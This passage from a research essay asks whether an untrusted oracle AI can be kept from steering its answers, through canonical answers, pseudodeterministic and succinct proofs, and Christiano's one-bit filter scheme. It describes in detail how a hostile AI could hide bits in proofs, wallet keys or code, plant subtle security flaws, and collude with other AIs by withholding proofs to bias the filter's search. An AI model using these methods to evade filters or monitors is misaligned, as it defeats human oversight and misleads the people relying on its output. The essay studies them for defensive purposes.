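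For some logical formulas, solving the problem can now be faster than checking a proof of the answer. Akmal and colleagues can check a proof that a formula has no valid setting in slightly less than 2^(n/2) steps, where n is the number of variables and each clause has at most some fixed number of them. In October 2026, according to Chukhin, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that count the valid settings of such formulas in 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Once the formulas are long enough, these algorithms take fewer steps than checking Akmal and colleagues' proof. Chukhin notes that the new results are not known to give a much faster algorithm for the orthogonal vectors problem.

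### Letting a program define the answer

Each of these proofs exploits the structure of one particular problem. A more general approach is to define the canonical answer as the output of a fixed deterministic program. For example, a delivery company could publish its route-planning program and declare its output the canonical route. Because the program is deterministic, each list of addresses has exactly one canonical route. The AI has to prove that the program outputs this route, but not that the route comes first among all valid routes in some order. The verifier should still check that the route is valid, in case the program has a bug.

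In delegated computation, a powerful prover runs a program and proves the result to a weaker verifier, which may be too slow to rerun the program itself. One of the two main results that Goemans and colleagues describe is a 2008 protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum for computations that a circuit with few layers can carry out. The prover makes a claim about the circuit's output, and the sum-check protocol reduces it, one layer at a time, to a claim about the input, which the verifier can check for itself. The verifier's running time is proportional to the length of the input, apart from logarithmic factors.

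The number of rounds grows with the circuit's depth, which is its number of layers. Adding up a million numbers in pairs takes only 20 layers, because each layer halves how many numbers are left. But if every step of a program depends on the one before, the circuit may need about as many layers as the program has steps, and the verifier would then save little or no work compared with running the program itself.

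In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a protocol with a constant number of rounds. It works for any program that runs in polynomial time and uses at most n^0.499 bits of working memory on an input of n bits. For a million-bit input, this is about 1,000 bits, ignoring constants, which is too little for many ordinary programs. The prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier again takes time roughly proportional to n.

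### Succinct proofs in practice

Many working systems instead use succinct proofs, which are short and can be checked by anyone without exchanging messages with the prover. A popular way to make them is a zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine), a simulated processor that produces a proof along with the program's output. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains the basic method. The prover writes the run as a table with one row for each clock cycle and one column for each of the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. The prover then proves that each row follows from the previous one by the processor's rules. A longer run needs a longer table, so the prover's work increases with the number of cycles.

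Succinct proofs give a weaker guarantee than the protocols above, whose guarantees hold against every possible prover. Proofs of false results exist, and the user relies on cryptography to make them too hard to find. Whether that is safe depends on how capable the AI is. Some systems, such as Groth16, also need a setup step that creates a secret, and anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. People suspected the same kind of trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. An AI may also be able to produce many valid proofs of the same run, unlike in protocols that allow only one valid message at each step.

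*Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) tested a carbon-footprint calculation and found that generating the proof took 99.6% of the running time. Checking took between 0.04 seconds for one business activity and 0.73 seconds for a combined proof of 30. But the simplest version of the 30-activity program runs in 0.06 seconds without a proof, so a user who only wanted the right answer would do better to run the program than to check the proof.

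*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Checking that the compiler had run correctly took 48 to 69 seconds for source files of 0.14 to 83 kilobytes, and the largest proofs were about 114 megabytes. An ordinary computer usually compiles files of this size in a second or so. But verification time hardly grew with file size, so for much longer computations, checking the proof could be faster than rerunning the computation. Proving time would then be the difficulty, because at an overhead of 250 times, a one-day run would take 250 days to prove on the same hardware.

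Proofs can be much smaller than this. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) reports that a proof that an optimiser had run correctly was about 223 kilobytes in one format and 260 bytes in Groth16. The overhead also depends on what the program does. When the optimiser chose a portfolio of shares, scoring the candidate portfolios took 17% of the normal running time but 74% of the cycles to be proved. Hashing, which compresses data into a short fingerprint, took 40% of the running time but less than 1% of the cycles.

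### What the AI can still contribute

If a program defines the answer, a program that solves the problem in a reasonable time must already exist, so the AI adds speed but no new idea. Suppose people had defined the canonical answer to 3-SUM, before October 2026, as the output of the standard n² program. An AI with the new algorithm would still have had to run the old program and prove that it had done so. If they had instead defined the answer as the first triple by position, the AI could have found it by any method.

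The AI could also write the program, but it would then have many correct programs to choose from instead of many correct answers. If it could predict the questions, it might choose a program whose answers suited its aims, much as the attacker in Bernstein and colleagues' analysis tries many recipes for generating an elliptic curve.

The program could also be a language model. If its weights, instructions and random seed are fixed, each question has exactly one output, and that output is canonical as long as it is valid. A proof of correct execution would stop whoever runs the model from substituting another output, or from trying different seeds until a convenient one appears. But if training has left the model with a tendency to write code with a subtle security flaw, the canonical answer will contain the flaw, and the proof will confirm that the model wrote it.

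Anyone who has the model's weights can check its outputs by running it again. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that checking a 30-billion-parameter model this way cut the information an attacker could smuggle out in its responses to less than 0.5% of the original amount, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. They had to allow for small, legitimate differences between runs because language models are not fully deterministic in practice. For the output to be canonical, the definition would also have to specify the arithmetic exactly, including the order in which the computer adds numbers. A verifier that reruns the model needs as much computing power as the model does, unless it checks only a random sample of the answers.

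## Which questions that people would ask have a provable single answer?

A competition gives a better idea of what people might ask an oracle AI than graph isomorphism, which few will ask about. In *Contest* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle, and readers posted about 60 proposals. They suggested asking for stock prices, earthquake warnings, a nuclear arms treaty, the passwords of abandoned Bitcoin wallets, proofs of famous theorems and advice on which research to fund.

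Each question in Armstrong's contest had to suit one of two kinds of oracle. A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only if a chance event hides its answer from people, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Armstrong also asked entrants to explain how to score the answer, so checkable questions were probably more common in the contest than in everyday conversation.

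People today mostly use chatbots for things other than questions with a provable single answer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming has a relatively small share. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives 29% for practical guidance, including tutoring at about 10% of all messages, and 24% each for seeking information and writing.

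A question has to pass three tests before an AI can prove that its answer is canonical:

1. A computer can check whether an answer is valid.
2. People can state a rule that picks one valid answer.
3. The AI can prove that no valid answer comes earlier under that rule.

| Question | How a computer can check an answer | Possible canonical rule | Can the AI prove that nothing earlier is valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
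| What are the prime factors of this number? | Multiply them and test that each is prime | Increasing order | Yes, because there is only one answer |
| Is this theorem true? | Run a proof checker on a proof or disproof | None needed | Yes, if a proof or disproof exists |
| Prove this theorem | Run a proof checker | Shortest proof | Rarely |
| Write a program that prints this text | Run the program | Shortest program | Only in small cases |
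| Write a program that meets this specification | Check a formal proof, if the specification is formal | Shortest program | Rarely |
| What will this share cost next month? | Wait a month | None needed | Not at the time of asking |
| Which research team should we fund? | No way to check | None that helps | The question does not arise |

About ten of the contest proposals pass the first test. Nearly all the others depend on somebody's judgement or on events that have not happened yet.

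### Factoring has one answer by nature

RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can recover two large primes from their product. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which Stephen Weis factored with Claude on 19 September 2026.

Factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is about 1,100 graphics processors running continuously. Checking the result takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. Anyone can check the last three digits by hand. The two primes end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

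The verifier also has to confirm that both factors are prime, and there are fast tests for this. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order, so a rule that fixes the order leaves the AI nothing to choose. Without that rule, the AI could send one bit by choosing which prime to write first. If the question asked for only one prime factor, the AI could also send one bit by choosing which one to name.

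For this kind of question, the limit is whether the AI can find the answer. RSA-896 was the second factoring record in 16 days, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that ordinary computers still cannot factor RSA-2048, a size in common use.

In the contest entry about Bitcoin wallets, a computer can also quickly test whether a key opens a wallet, but more than one key may work. An address in Bitcoin's original format is a 160-bit fingerprint of a public key, and there are about 2²⁵⁶ private keys, so on average about 2⁹⁶ of them fit each address. The entrant argued that nobody would read the AI's answer, since a program would paste it straight into the wallet, but spending the coins publishes the matching public key on Bitcoin's ledger. An AI that could find many of these keys could therefore use its choice of key to send up to 96 bits to anyone watching.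 If the owner has spent from the address before, the public key is already on the ledger and only one private key matches it.

### A theorem has one verdict and many proofs

One entrant in 2019 suggested asking an oracle for a Lean proof of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and warned that people might not be able to interpret the proof. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, fits that description well.

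"Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" has a one-bit answer. The verifier releases "true" if the AI supplies a proof that passes the checks, "false" if it supplies a disproof, and ⊥ if it supplies neither. If the proof system is consistent, the AI cannot prove both verdicts, so it cannot get the verifier to release the wrong one.

The AI should not write the formal statement, just as it should not write the formulas given to SAT solvers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it, and put it in a separate file. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

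The proof itself is not unique. Alpöge's original has 175,187 files. On 25 November 2026, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted two rewritten versions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all the versions have identical theorem statements and that six proof checkers accepted the compact one.

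If an AI writing the original had one free choice between two options in every hundred lines, such as the order of two lemmas, it could hide 170,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes. At the same rate, it could hide 760 bits in the compact version, still enough for a sentence of 95 characters.

### Could the shortest proof be canonical?

In the 2019 comments on the contest, one entrant assumed that a correct proof in a formal language could contain no hidden message. Armstrong replied that he could easily hide one by adding extra lemmas and steps. Another commenter suggested asking for the shortest proof. The AI would have to convince a simple checker that no shorter proof existed, and people would never see that argument. Someone else proposed using dictionary order to choose between proofs.

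The Riemann proof shows how hard the rule would be to enforce. *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, an article on the Chinese technology news site ITHome, describes an attempt to shorten the original proof by automatically deleting everything the final theorems did not use. This removed only about 8% of the code, and the result never compiled. Sernau got much further by expanding all the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplifying it, and packing it up again. Some parts needed new arguments.

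Even the compact version is probably not the shortest. A developer quoted by ITHome had finished about 70% of another version in 35,000 lines when Sernau's appeared. At that rate the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines.

In principle, a formal proof can be proven the shortest, because there are only finitely many shorter texts and a checker can test each one. But if the compact version averages 40 characters a line, the number of shorter texts has about six million digits. A general shortcut is unlikely because finding a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, since "this formula has a valid setting" is a theorem with a short proof whenever it is true. By the collapse theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, a constant-round protocol that enforced a canonical proof for every theorem would therefore collapse the polynomial hierarchy. A particular short theorem could still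 have a provably shortest proof.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

If the verifier releases only the word "true" and deletes the proof, the AI's choice of proof no longer matters. The verdict alone is enough for some purposes. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. People using the test need to know only that the hypothesis is true, so a trustworthy verdict would be as useful to them as a proof.

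Mathematicians usually want more than that. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work explaining the new ideas in the proof. This work has barely started. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that even the shortened code is not easy to understand, and ITHome reported that no mathematician had read the short version through. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, and reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

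An explanation gives an AI even more freedom than a proof does. Two good explanations of the same theorem can stress different ideas and suggest different next steps, and a proof checker can't determine which is better. An AI trying to steer mathematicians toward one problem rather than another could probably influence them more through its explanation than through the lemmas in its proof.

### Why the shortest program is usually out of reach

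In one contest entry, the task was to write a short program that prints a given string of data, with a larger reward for a shorter program. Choosing the shortest program, with ties broken by dictionary order, seems like a natural canonical rule, and it gives a provable single answer in a simple enough programming language.

A simple language has two instructions, D, which doubles the number, and I, which adds one. The task is to turn 1 into 10. No program with three or fewer instructions can do it, because each instruction at most doubles the number, so three give at most 8. Only two programs with four instructions work. DDID gives 2, 4, 5, 10, and IDID gives the same numbers. Only DDDD and DDDI come before DDID in dictionary order, and they end at 16 and 9. This is a short proof that DDID is the canonical answer, meaning the first in dictionary order among the shortest programs that work.

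In a full programming language, no general method can find the shortest program that prints a given string. Suppose a program M, 10,000 characters long, could compute the length of that shortest program for any string.

1. Write a new program that goes through all strings in order and runs M on each of them.
2. Have it stop at the first string whose shortest program is longer than a million characters, and print that string. Such strings must exist, because there are more strings than programs of up to a million characters.
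3. The new program consists of M and a few extra lines, so it might be 11,000 characters long. It has just printed a string that no program of up to a million characters can print.

This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. The same argument works for a longer M if we replace a million with a larger number.

An AI might still happen to find the shortest program for a particular string, but for most strings it could not prove that it had. To see why, we can replace M with a program that searches through all formal proofs until it finds one showing that some string needs a program of more than a million characters, and then prints that string. The proof checker and search loop take up far less than a million characters, so if the search ever succeeded, a short program would have printed the string and the proof would be wrong. A proof system that proves only true statements therefore contains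 no such proof for any string, even though almost all sufficiently long strings do need a program that long. This limit applies however capable the AI is.

The difficulty is that a shorter program may run for years without stopping, and there is no general way to know whether it will eventually print the right string. A time limit solves this. If the rule is "the shortest program that prints the string within a million steps", the verifier can test any candidate by running it for a million steps. But there are still far too many candidates to test them all. With 95 printable characters, there are about eight billion texts of up to five characters. For a 600-character program, which might fill 20 lines, the number of shorter texts has nearly 1,200 digits.

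### Programs that have to work on every input

People usually want a program that works on every input, such as one that sorts any list. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets a specification like that. But an AI can write a program together with a formal proof that the program meets its specification. A proof checker can confirm the proof, so the first test is no obstacle.

The third test takes much more work, because each earlier program must be ruled out, either by its own counterexample or by an argument that covers many programs at once. Such arguments exist for tiny languages like the one with D and I, but they become rare once programs have loops and memory.

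Con-leche and con-ron, two programs from 2026, were among those that checked the Riemann proof. As the Lean and Mathlib communities explain, each comes with a formal proof, assuming set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This is a good reason to trust either checker, but it does not single one out, because different programs can have this property, including a useless one that rejects everything.

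Formal proofs do limit steering, because an AI cannot hide a flaw that the specification forbids. For example, if the specification requires that a program never read memory outside its own data, a proof of correctness rules out every back door that depends on reading such memory. The AI can still steer whatever the specification leaves out.

Suppose the specification for a login program says that it must accept the right password and reject all others. A program that compares the two passwords one character at a time, and stops at the first mismatch, meets this specification. But it takes slightly longer when the first few characters are right, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find an eight-character password in at most 760 guesses, instead of about 7 × 10¹⁵. The specification could rule this out by requiring a constant running time, but only if somebody thinks to include that.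 If the AI also writes the specification, it can choose which flaws the specification fails to rule out.

Asking for a result instead of a program often helps. "Sort this list of numbers" has one valid answer, while "write a sorting program" has a huge number of them. The same approach works for part of a contest entry called "Bug Finder", which asked an oracle for the most serious bug in some code. Which bug is most serious is a matter of opinion, but the question "What is the first input, in dictionary order, that makes this program crash?" has a single answer. If inputs are four bytes long, there are about 4.3 billion of them, and a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in 72 minutes without any AI. For longer inputs, the AI could prove that no earlier input causes a crash, using the same kind of formal proof that shows a program is safe.

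### Forecasts, medical advice and policy

Forecasts were popular in the contest. A question such as "What will this share cost on 1 March?" has exactly one correct answer, so it needs no canonical rule. It fails the first test because nobody can check the answer until March. That delay may be acceptable for training the counterfactual oracle, which gets its reward after the event, but a verifier that has to release an answer today has nothing to check it against.

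A probability forecast is harder still. One entry proposed the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, but neither score determines whether 70% was a valid answer.

The same entrant, who had taken part in a forecasting project, described how a precise question can miss the point. Two countries signed a peace treaty that broke down two days later. Most forecasters had doubted there would be lasting peace and given a treaty a low probability, so their forecasts were scored as wrong. Asking instead whether a country will be "safe" in the ordinary sense of the word turns the question into a prediction of what people will think.

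One entry on medicine started from 100 mice with cancer whose treatments and survival times researchers had already recorded. The oracle would write a program to estimate how long a mouse with a given cancer and treatment would live. A computer could score the program on accuracy, with a penalty for length because a plain list of the 100 survival times would otherwise get a perfect score. But a good score on old data is only indirect evidence of what a doctor wants to know, which is what will help the next patient. Even if a rule picked the highest-scoring program for release, people would still have to decide whether to trust it.

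Policy questions have the further problem that people see the results of only one choice. One entrant wanted the oracle to choose, from a list of companies that run prisons, the one whose prisoners would do the least harm by reoffending. The oracle would be scored on the reoffending rate eight years later. That rate would show how the chosen company had done, but not how the same prisoners would have fared elsewhere. To measure harm, people would also have to agree on how much worse a robbery is than a theft.

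In Armstrong's own example, a low-bandwidth oracle names which of a million AI safety projects people should fund. They fund that team and a second one picked at random, and after a year they reward the oracle if they judge that its team did better. Their opinion is the only standard. An oracle that chose the second-best team for reasons of its own would still be rewarded nearly every time, and the choice among a million teams carries about 20 bits.

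A canonical answer has to be valid, and for questions like these nobody can write down what makes an answer valid. A rule such as "always reply with the first word in the dictionary" would still force a single answer, but it would be useless.

### Can people break such questions into formal parts?

One reply is that most loose questions contain precise ones. Suppose a patient asks which of several drugs to take. Part of the question could become "Which of these drugs had the highest five-year survival rate in this table of trials, leaving out any that interact with the medicines on this list?" With a rule for ties, this question has one answer, and a computer can check it quickly.

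But somebody has to decide which trials belong in the table, whether the patient resembles the people in them, and how much nausea an extra month of life is worth. An AI that makes those decisions can choose in advance which treatment comes out best, and every formal step will still check out. To prevent this, people would have to divide up the question themselves, and in this example an ordinary database query could then produce the answer.

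The reply is more convincing when a loose question contains a hard calculation. A health service that wants to build 20 clinics has to decide for itself how to weigh travel time against cost. Once it has written down a formula, its own computers may be unable to find the best 20 sites. An AI can find them and try to prove that they are best, as with the linear programs and certified schedules of earlier sections. The AI then provides an answer that people could not easily get elsewhere, without influencing the formula.

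The figures for ChatGPT allow a rough estimate for everyday use. Suppose half of the tutoring messages are exercises with one right answer (5% of all messages), a lookup in an agreed reference work could settle a third of the requests for information (8%), and calculations and precisely specified programming tasks add another 2%. The total would be 15% of messages. The half, the third and the 2% are guesses, but counting every tutoring message, every request for information and everything outside the three main topics would still give only 57%.

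The contest gives a lower figure, about four entries out of 60, or 7%. The three entries that asked for proofs of theorems would pass all three tests if people accepted a verdict without the proof, although one of those entrants planned to publish the proofs for money and couldn't earn it with a verdict alone. The wallet entry passes for addresses whose public key is on the ledger.

The share of questions is a poor measure of their value, since one verdict on a major conjecture may matter more than a million homework answers. But most of the questions in the 15% don't need an untrusted AI, because a calculator, a search engine or a textbook can already answer them. The questions with a provable single answer that do need a very capable AI are mainly factoring and similar problems, verdicts on theorems, and optimisation problems whose goals people have already written down.

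## Can the AI's choice be removed without proving the answer canonical?

For most theorems and programs, nobody can prove that an answer comes first under a canonical rule. Several people have therefore looked for other ways to stop an AI from choosing among valid answers. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed using rewards and punishments, but he later concluded that his scheme did not work. The weakness that made it fail also appears in later proposals.

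### A filter that reports only "yes" or "no"

Christiano imagined a hostile AI that can communicate only through a filter that people control. They can also reward or punish the AI, and it cares more about this than about harming them. Suppose they want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano's filter withholds the proof and reports only whether it received a valid one, because even a valid proof could also contain a threat or a hidden message. The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't signal through its timing. People reward the AI for a "yes" and punish it for a "no".

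The AI can't cause a false "yes", because the filter checks the proof. It can cause a false "no" by withholding a proof it has found, but then it receives the punishment.

These one-bit reports are enough to extract a whole proof:

1. People ask an AI for a proof one bit long, then ask a fresh AI for a proof two bits long, and continue until the filter reports "yes".
2. They ask another fresh AI for a valid proof of that length that starts with 0. If the filter reports "no", they take the first bit to be 1.
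3. They find each of the remaining bits in the same way, with a new AI for every question.

This is the bit-by-bit search described earlier, except that the threat of punishment takes the place of a proof for every "no". If each AI does its best, the result is the shortest proof the AIs could find, and the first in dictionary order among those of that length. No AI picked this answer, but Christiano warned that it can still be harmful. For example, if almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, this method would probably produce a deadly one.

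The method takes about two questions per bit. At 40 characters a line, the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 24 million bits, so extracting it at ten minutes a question would take more than 900 years.

### Eighty questions for a proof of length a trillion

Christiano also described a shortcut that needs about 80 questions for a trillion-bit proof, or about 13 hours at ten minutes each. People use half of the questions to find the proof's length. They first ask for a proof of at most 500 billion bits, then of at most 250 or 750 billion, depending on the reply. Each question halves the range, so 40 questions reduce a trillion possible lengths to one.

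The answers to the other 40 questions show how many random constraints a valid proof can meet. With enough constraints, only one of the proofs the AIs can find will meet them all. The filter can then release the last AI's proof in full, because that AI had no other proof to choose. The result is a random valid proof, not the earliest one.

Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that random constraints can isolate a single answer. To make a constraint, the verifier tosses a coin for each bit position to decide whether that position counts. It then tosses one more coin to decide whether the counted positions must contain an even or odd number of 1s. Each answer has a one-in-two chance of meeting the constraint. For any two different answers, knowing whether one meets it gives no information about whether the other does.

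The three-variable formula from earlier has the valid settings 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Suppose the first constraint requires an even number of 1s in bits 1 and 3. Only 101 and 111 meet it. If the second requires an even number of 1s in bits 2 and 3, only 111 remains.

Each constraint halves the average number of valid answers left, so k constraints reduce N answers to an average of N/2^k, and it takes about log₂ N constraints to reach an average of one. If N is 1,024, that takes ten constraints. The actual number left can differ from the average. If the answers passed or failed independently, ten constraints would leave exactly one answer about 37% of the time, none about 37%, and more than one about 26%.

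The constraints guarantee a minimum chance of leaving exactly one answer, even though they don't make the answers fully independent. With 1,024 answers and 11 constraints, any given answer meets all 11 with probability 1/2,048. If it does, each of the other 1,023 still has only a 1/2,048 chance of doing so, and the chance that any of them does is less than one half. The given answer is therefore the only one left with probability at least 1/4,096. Adding this up over all 1,024 answers gives at least a 1/4 chance that exactly one is left. For other values of N, however large, the right number of constraints gives a chance of at least 3/16. A few attempts with fresh constraints will usually isolate an answer.

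### How AIs can cheat by withholding proofs

The scheme's weak point is that a "no" comes without proof. One commenter, apophenia, noted that this lets the AI choose some of the bits. Another, jsteinhardt, commented on the post that the AIs could all settle on the earliest proof that contains some harmful message and withhold every proof that doesn't contain it.

In the three-variable example, honest AIs would produce 011. Suppose the AIs want 110 instead. The first AI, asked for a valid setting that starts with 0, withholds 011, so people conclude that the first bit is 1. The second, asked for one that starts with 10, withholds 100 and 101, so people conclude that the second bit is 1. The third, asked for one that starts with 110, supplies it. The AIs have chosen the answer, and only two of them had to accept a punishment.

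The shortcut lets AIs cheat with fewer punishments. Suppose there are 1,024 valid proofs, and people look for the right number of constraints between 0 and 15. They first ask for a proof that meets eight constraints. About four proofs do, but if the AI withholds them, people conclude that the number is at most seven. Honest replies to the remaining questions then lead them to seven, which leaves the last AI about eight proofs to choose from, or three bits of choice, after only one punishment.

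Christiano at first argued that no AI would make this sacrifice, because each cares only about its own reward and the others can't repay it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AIs could cooperate without communicating by predicting one another's decisions. A commenter, jimrandomh, defended the scheme on its own assumptions, since every AI would prefer all of them being honest to all of them withholding. But jimrandomh thought those assumptions were very unlikely to hold. For example, an AI that took over the world might be able to undo its punishment.

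In April 2012 Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, raised the objection that Christiano accepted. An AI might commit to cooperating with other AIs before it knows whether it will lose by doing so. Suppose that in a conspiracy of 100 AIs, five would lose their reward and the other 95 would gain something they value far more. An AI that doesn't yet know which group it will be in would want to join. If it keeps its commitments, it will then withhold its proof even when it turns out to be one of the five.

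Wei Dai had described the underlying puzzle in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the millionth digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of its own favourite item or 10²⁰ of the loser's. Before either AI knows the digit, both would gain from a deal in which the winner hands over control, because each would then have an even chance of 10²⁰ instead of 10¹⁰. The puzzle is whether the winner should honour that deal once it knows the digit.

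Commenters disagreed on the answer, and one who had argued for keeping control ended up unsure how to think about such decisions. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that work with Christiano on a variant of the puzzle produced an idea that seemed to work.

Christiano replied to Wei Dai, "This scheme doesn't work", and added a similar correction to the post. The scheme depended on a prediction about how very capable AIs would reason, and nobody could prove the prediction. A pseudodeterministic proof needs no such prediction, because the AI has to prove each "no".

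As one remedy, jsteinhardt suggested asking only questions with unique answers. Withholding would then produce no answer instead of a different one, but this brings back the problem that few of the questions people ask have unique answers.

### Could the AI prove that its solution is the shortest?

Oscar Cunningham, another commenter on Christiano's post, proposed asking the AI for a solution and a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check the proof but print only the solution. With a rule for choosing between equally short solutions, this is a pseudodeterministic proof in a single written message. Cunningham suggested it about seven years before Goldwasser and colleagues published their definition of such proofs.

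Christiano answered that the AI would be smart but not omniscient. He expected a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but doubted they could find its shortest proof, let alone prove it was the shortest. Jonathan Graehl noted that testing every shorter text becomes impractical beyond about 2⁷⁰ texts, which covers only proofs of up to about 70 bits, or fewer than nine ordinary characters.

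The rapid shortening of the Riemann proof in November 2026 supports Christiano on this point. An AI asked for the shortest proof it can find could hold back a far shorter one without anybody noticing.

### Why hashing fails when thousands of bits are free

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving consider another form of random constraint. The verifier picks a random hash function that maps each answer to k bits, and accepts an answer only if all k bits are zero. The verifier raises k until the quality of the AI's answers drops. That k is a rough estimate of how many bits of choice the AI had.

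They reject this method because an AI has no efficient way to find an answer that hashes to zero when k is large. If it has to try valid answers one by one, it needs about 1,024 attempts for k = 10 and about 10³⁰¹ for k = 1,000. They suggest that k might be in the thousands or higher for practical tasks.

A smaller k would achieve little, because the AI can decide which freedom to give up. Suppose a program offers 1,000 harmless yes-or-no choices about spacing and one choice that matters, whether to include a subtle security flaw. With k = 20, the AI can write the flawed program and try different spacings until one hashes to zero, which takes about a million attempts. It has lost 20 bits of freedom, but only in the spacing. The hash requirement doesn't start to rule out the flawed program until k is close to 1,000.

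### A game that rewards unpredictable answers

Pfau and Irving propose training the AI in a game instead, following a suggestion by the researcher David Dalrymple. The aim is to make the AI choose so unpredictably that it can't pursue a hidden goal. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, play as follows:

1. Bob sees the question and secretly picks a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the test.
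3. If the test does not label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob tries to produce an answer that scores about as well and passes his own test. He wins only if he succeeds.

The last step stops Bob from labelling everything evil. Suppose the question is "Name a prime between 100 and 200", which has 21 valid answers. If Alice always replied 151, Bob could label 151 evil, offer 101 and win every time. Alice does best by giving each prime with equal probability, and Bob does best by labelling one prime at random, which wins him one game in 21. Pfau and Irving sketch a proof that, with unlimited computing power, this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

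Choosing at random is safe only if most valid answers are safe. Pfau and Irving's "weak goal" is for at most half of Alice's answers to be bad. To reach it, they assume that every bad answer has a good one near it that scores about as well, such as the same program without its flaws. They call this the symmetric solutions assumption.

The goal doesn't follow from the assumption as stated. Suppose a program has ten places where a subtle flaw could go, which gives 1,024 versions, and the score doesn't detect any of the flaws. Every flawed version becomes sound if somebody removes its flaws, so the assumption holds. But only one version has no flaws, and if Alice chose at random, she would produce it about 0.1% of the time. That probability would reach one half only if every bad answer had its own good counterpart.

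Pfau and Irving acknowledge that, with unlimited computing power, the game gives the same result as existing training methods that reward randomness directly. In practice, an AI can satisfy those methods by varying something unimportant, such as variable names. The game might avoid this if Bob could use only tests that a short prompt can describe. A short prompt can describe a program that leaves passwords unencrypted, but not an arbitrary renaming of its variables. The game also adds a risk that Alice and Bob share the same misaligned goals and collude.

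### Objections to the game

A commenter, called Ryan in one of the replies, objected that a test for bad features can also be reversed. If Alice always wrote sound programs, Bob would do best to label sound programs evil, and training would then push her towards writing flawed programs about half the time. Ryan saw no way to reduce that share to nearly zero.

A reply in defence of the game argued that few of Bob's possible tests concern safety. He would mostly test a harmless Alice for irrelevant features that her answers tend to lack. If Alice had a hidden goal, he would favour tests that conflict with it, forcing her to spread her answers out and making it hard for her to serve the same goal across many questions. The reply conceded that preventing almost all bad answers takes a much stronger assumption, which probably fails for back doors in code. At best, the game might prevent steering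 across many questions, but a single flaw could still get through.

Ryan preferred to penalise the AI for continuing its work in ways a careful human would be unlikely to choose. This directly discourages strange answers, whereas the game only spreads answers out. The reply was that such a penalty limits the AI to roughly human ability and needs a steady supply of human examples. Both are serious drawbacks if the purpose is to get research from an AI that is better at it than people are.

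No test of the game seems to have appeared since 2025. According to one of the replies, it would inspire confidence if researchers trained a model to write vulnerable code, then trained it on the game, and the rate of vulnerabilities fell back to normal in a reasonable number of steps. There is money for the theory, though. In 2025 the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million, named computational complexity theory as one of the areas it wants to support.

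### Can language models choose at random?

Alice's strategy depends on real randomness, which language models are not good at producing unaided. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared sequences of ten random integers from a true random generator with sequences from versions of the open model Llama 3.1. The true generator's sequences most often had three repeated integers. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, matched this, but none of the versions trained further as assistants did.

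*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how much an opponent could gain by learning a model's habits in an uneven version of matching pennies. In the ordinary game, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. Against six models, the opponent gained between 16% and 56% of the payoff it could expect against perfect play. When the models could use a randomiser, the gain was at most 14%, and for two of them it was indistinguishable from zero.

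A trusted source of random numbers would therefore help Alice a lot. But drawing a random program from all the correct ones is much harder than choosing heads or tails at random. And nobody can tell from a single program whether the AI drew it at random or chose it on purpose.

### Allowing a few canonical answers

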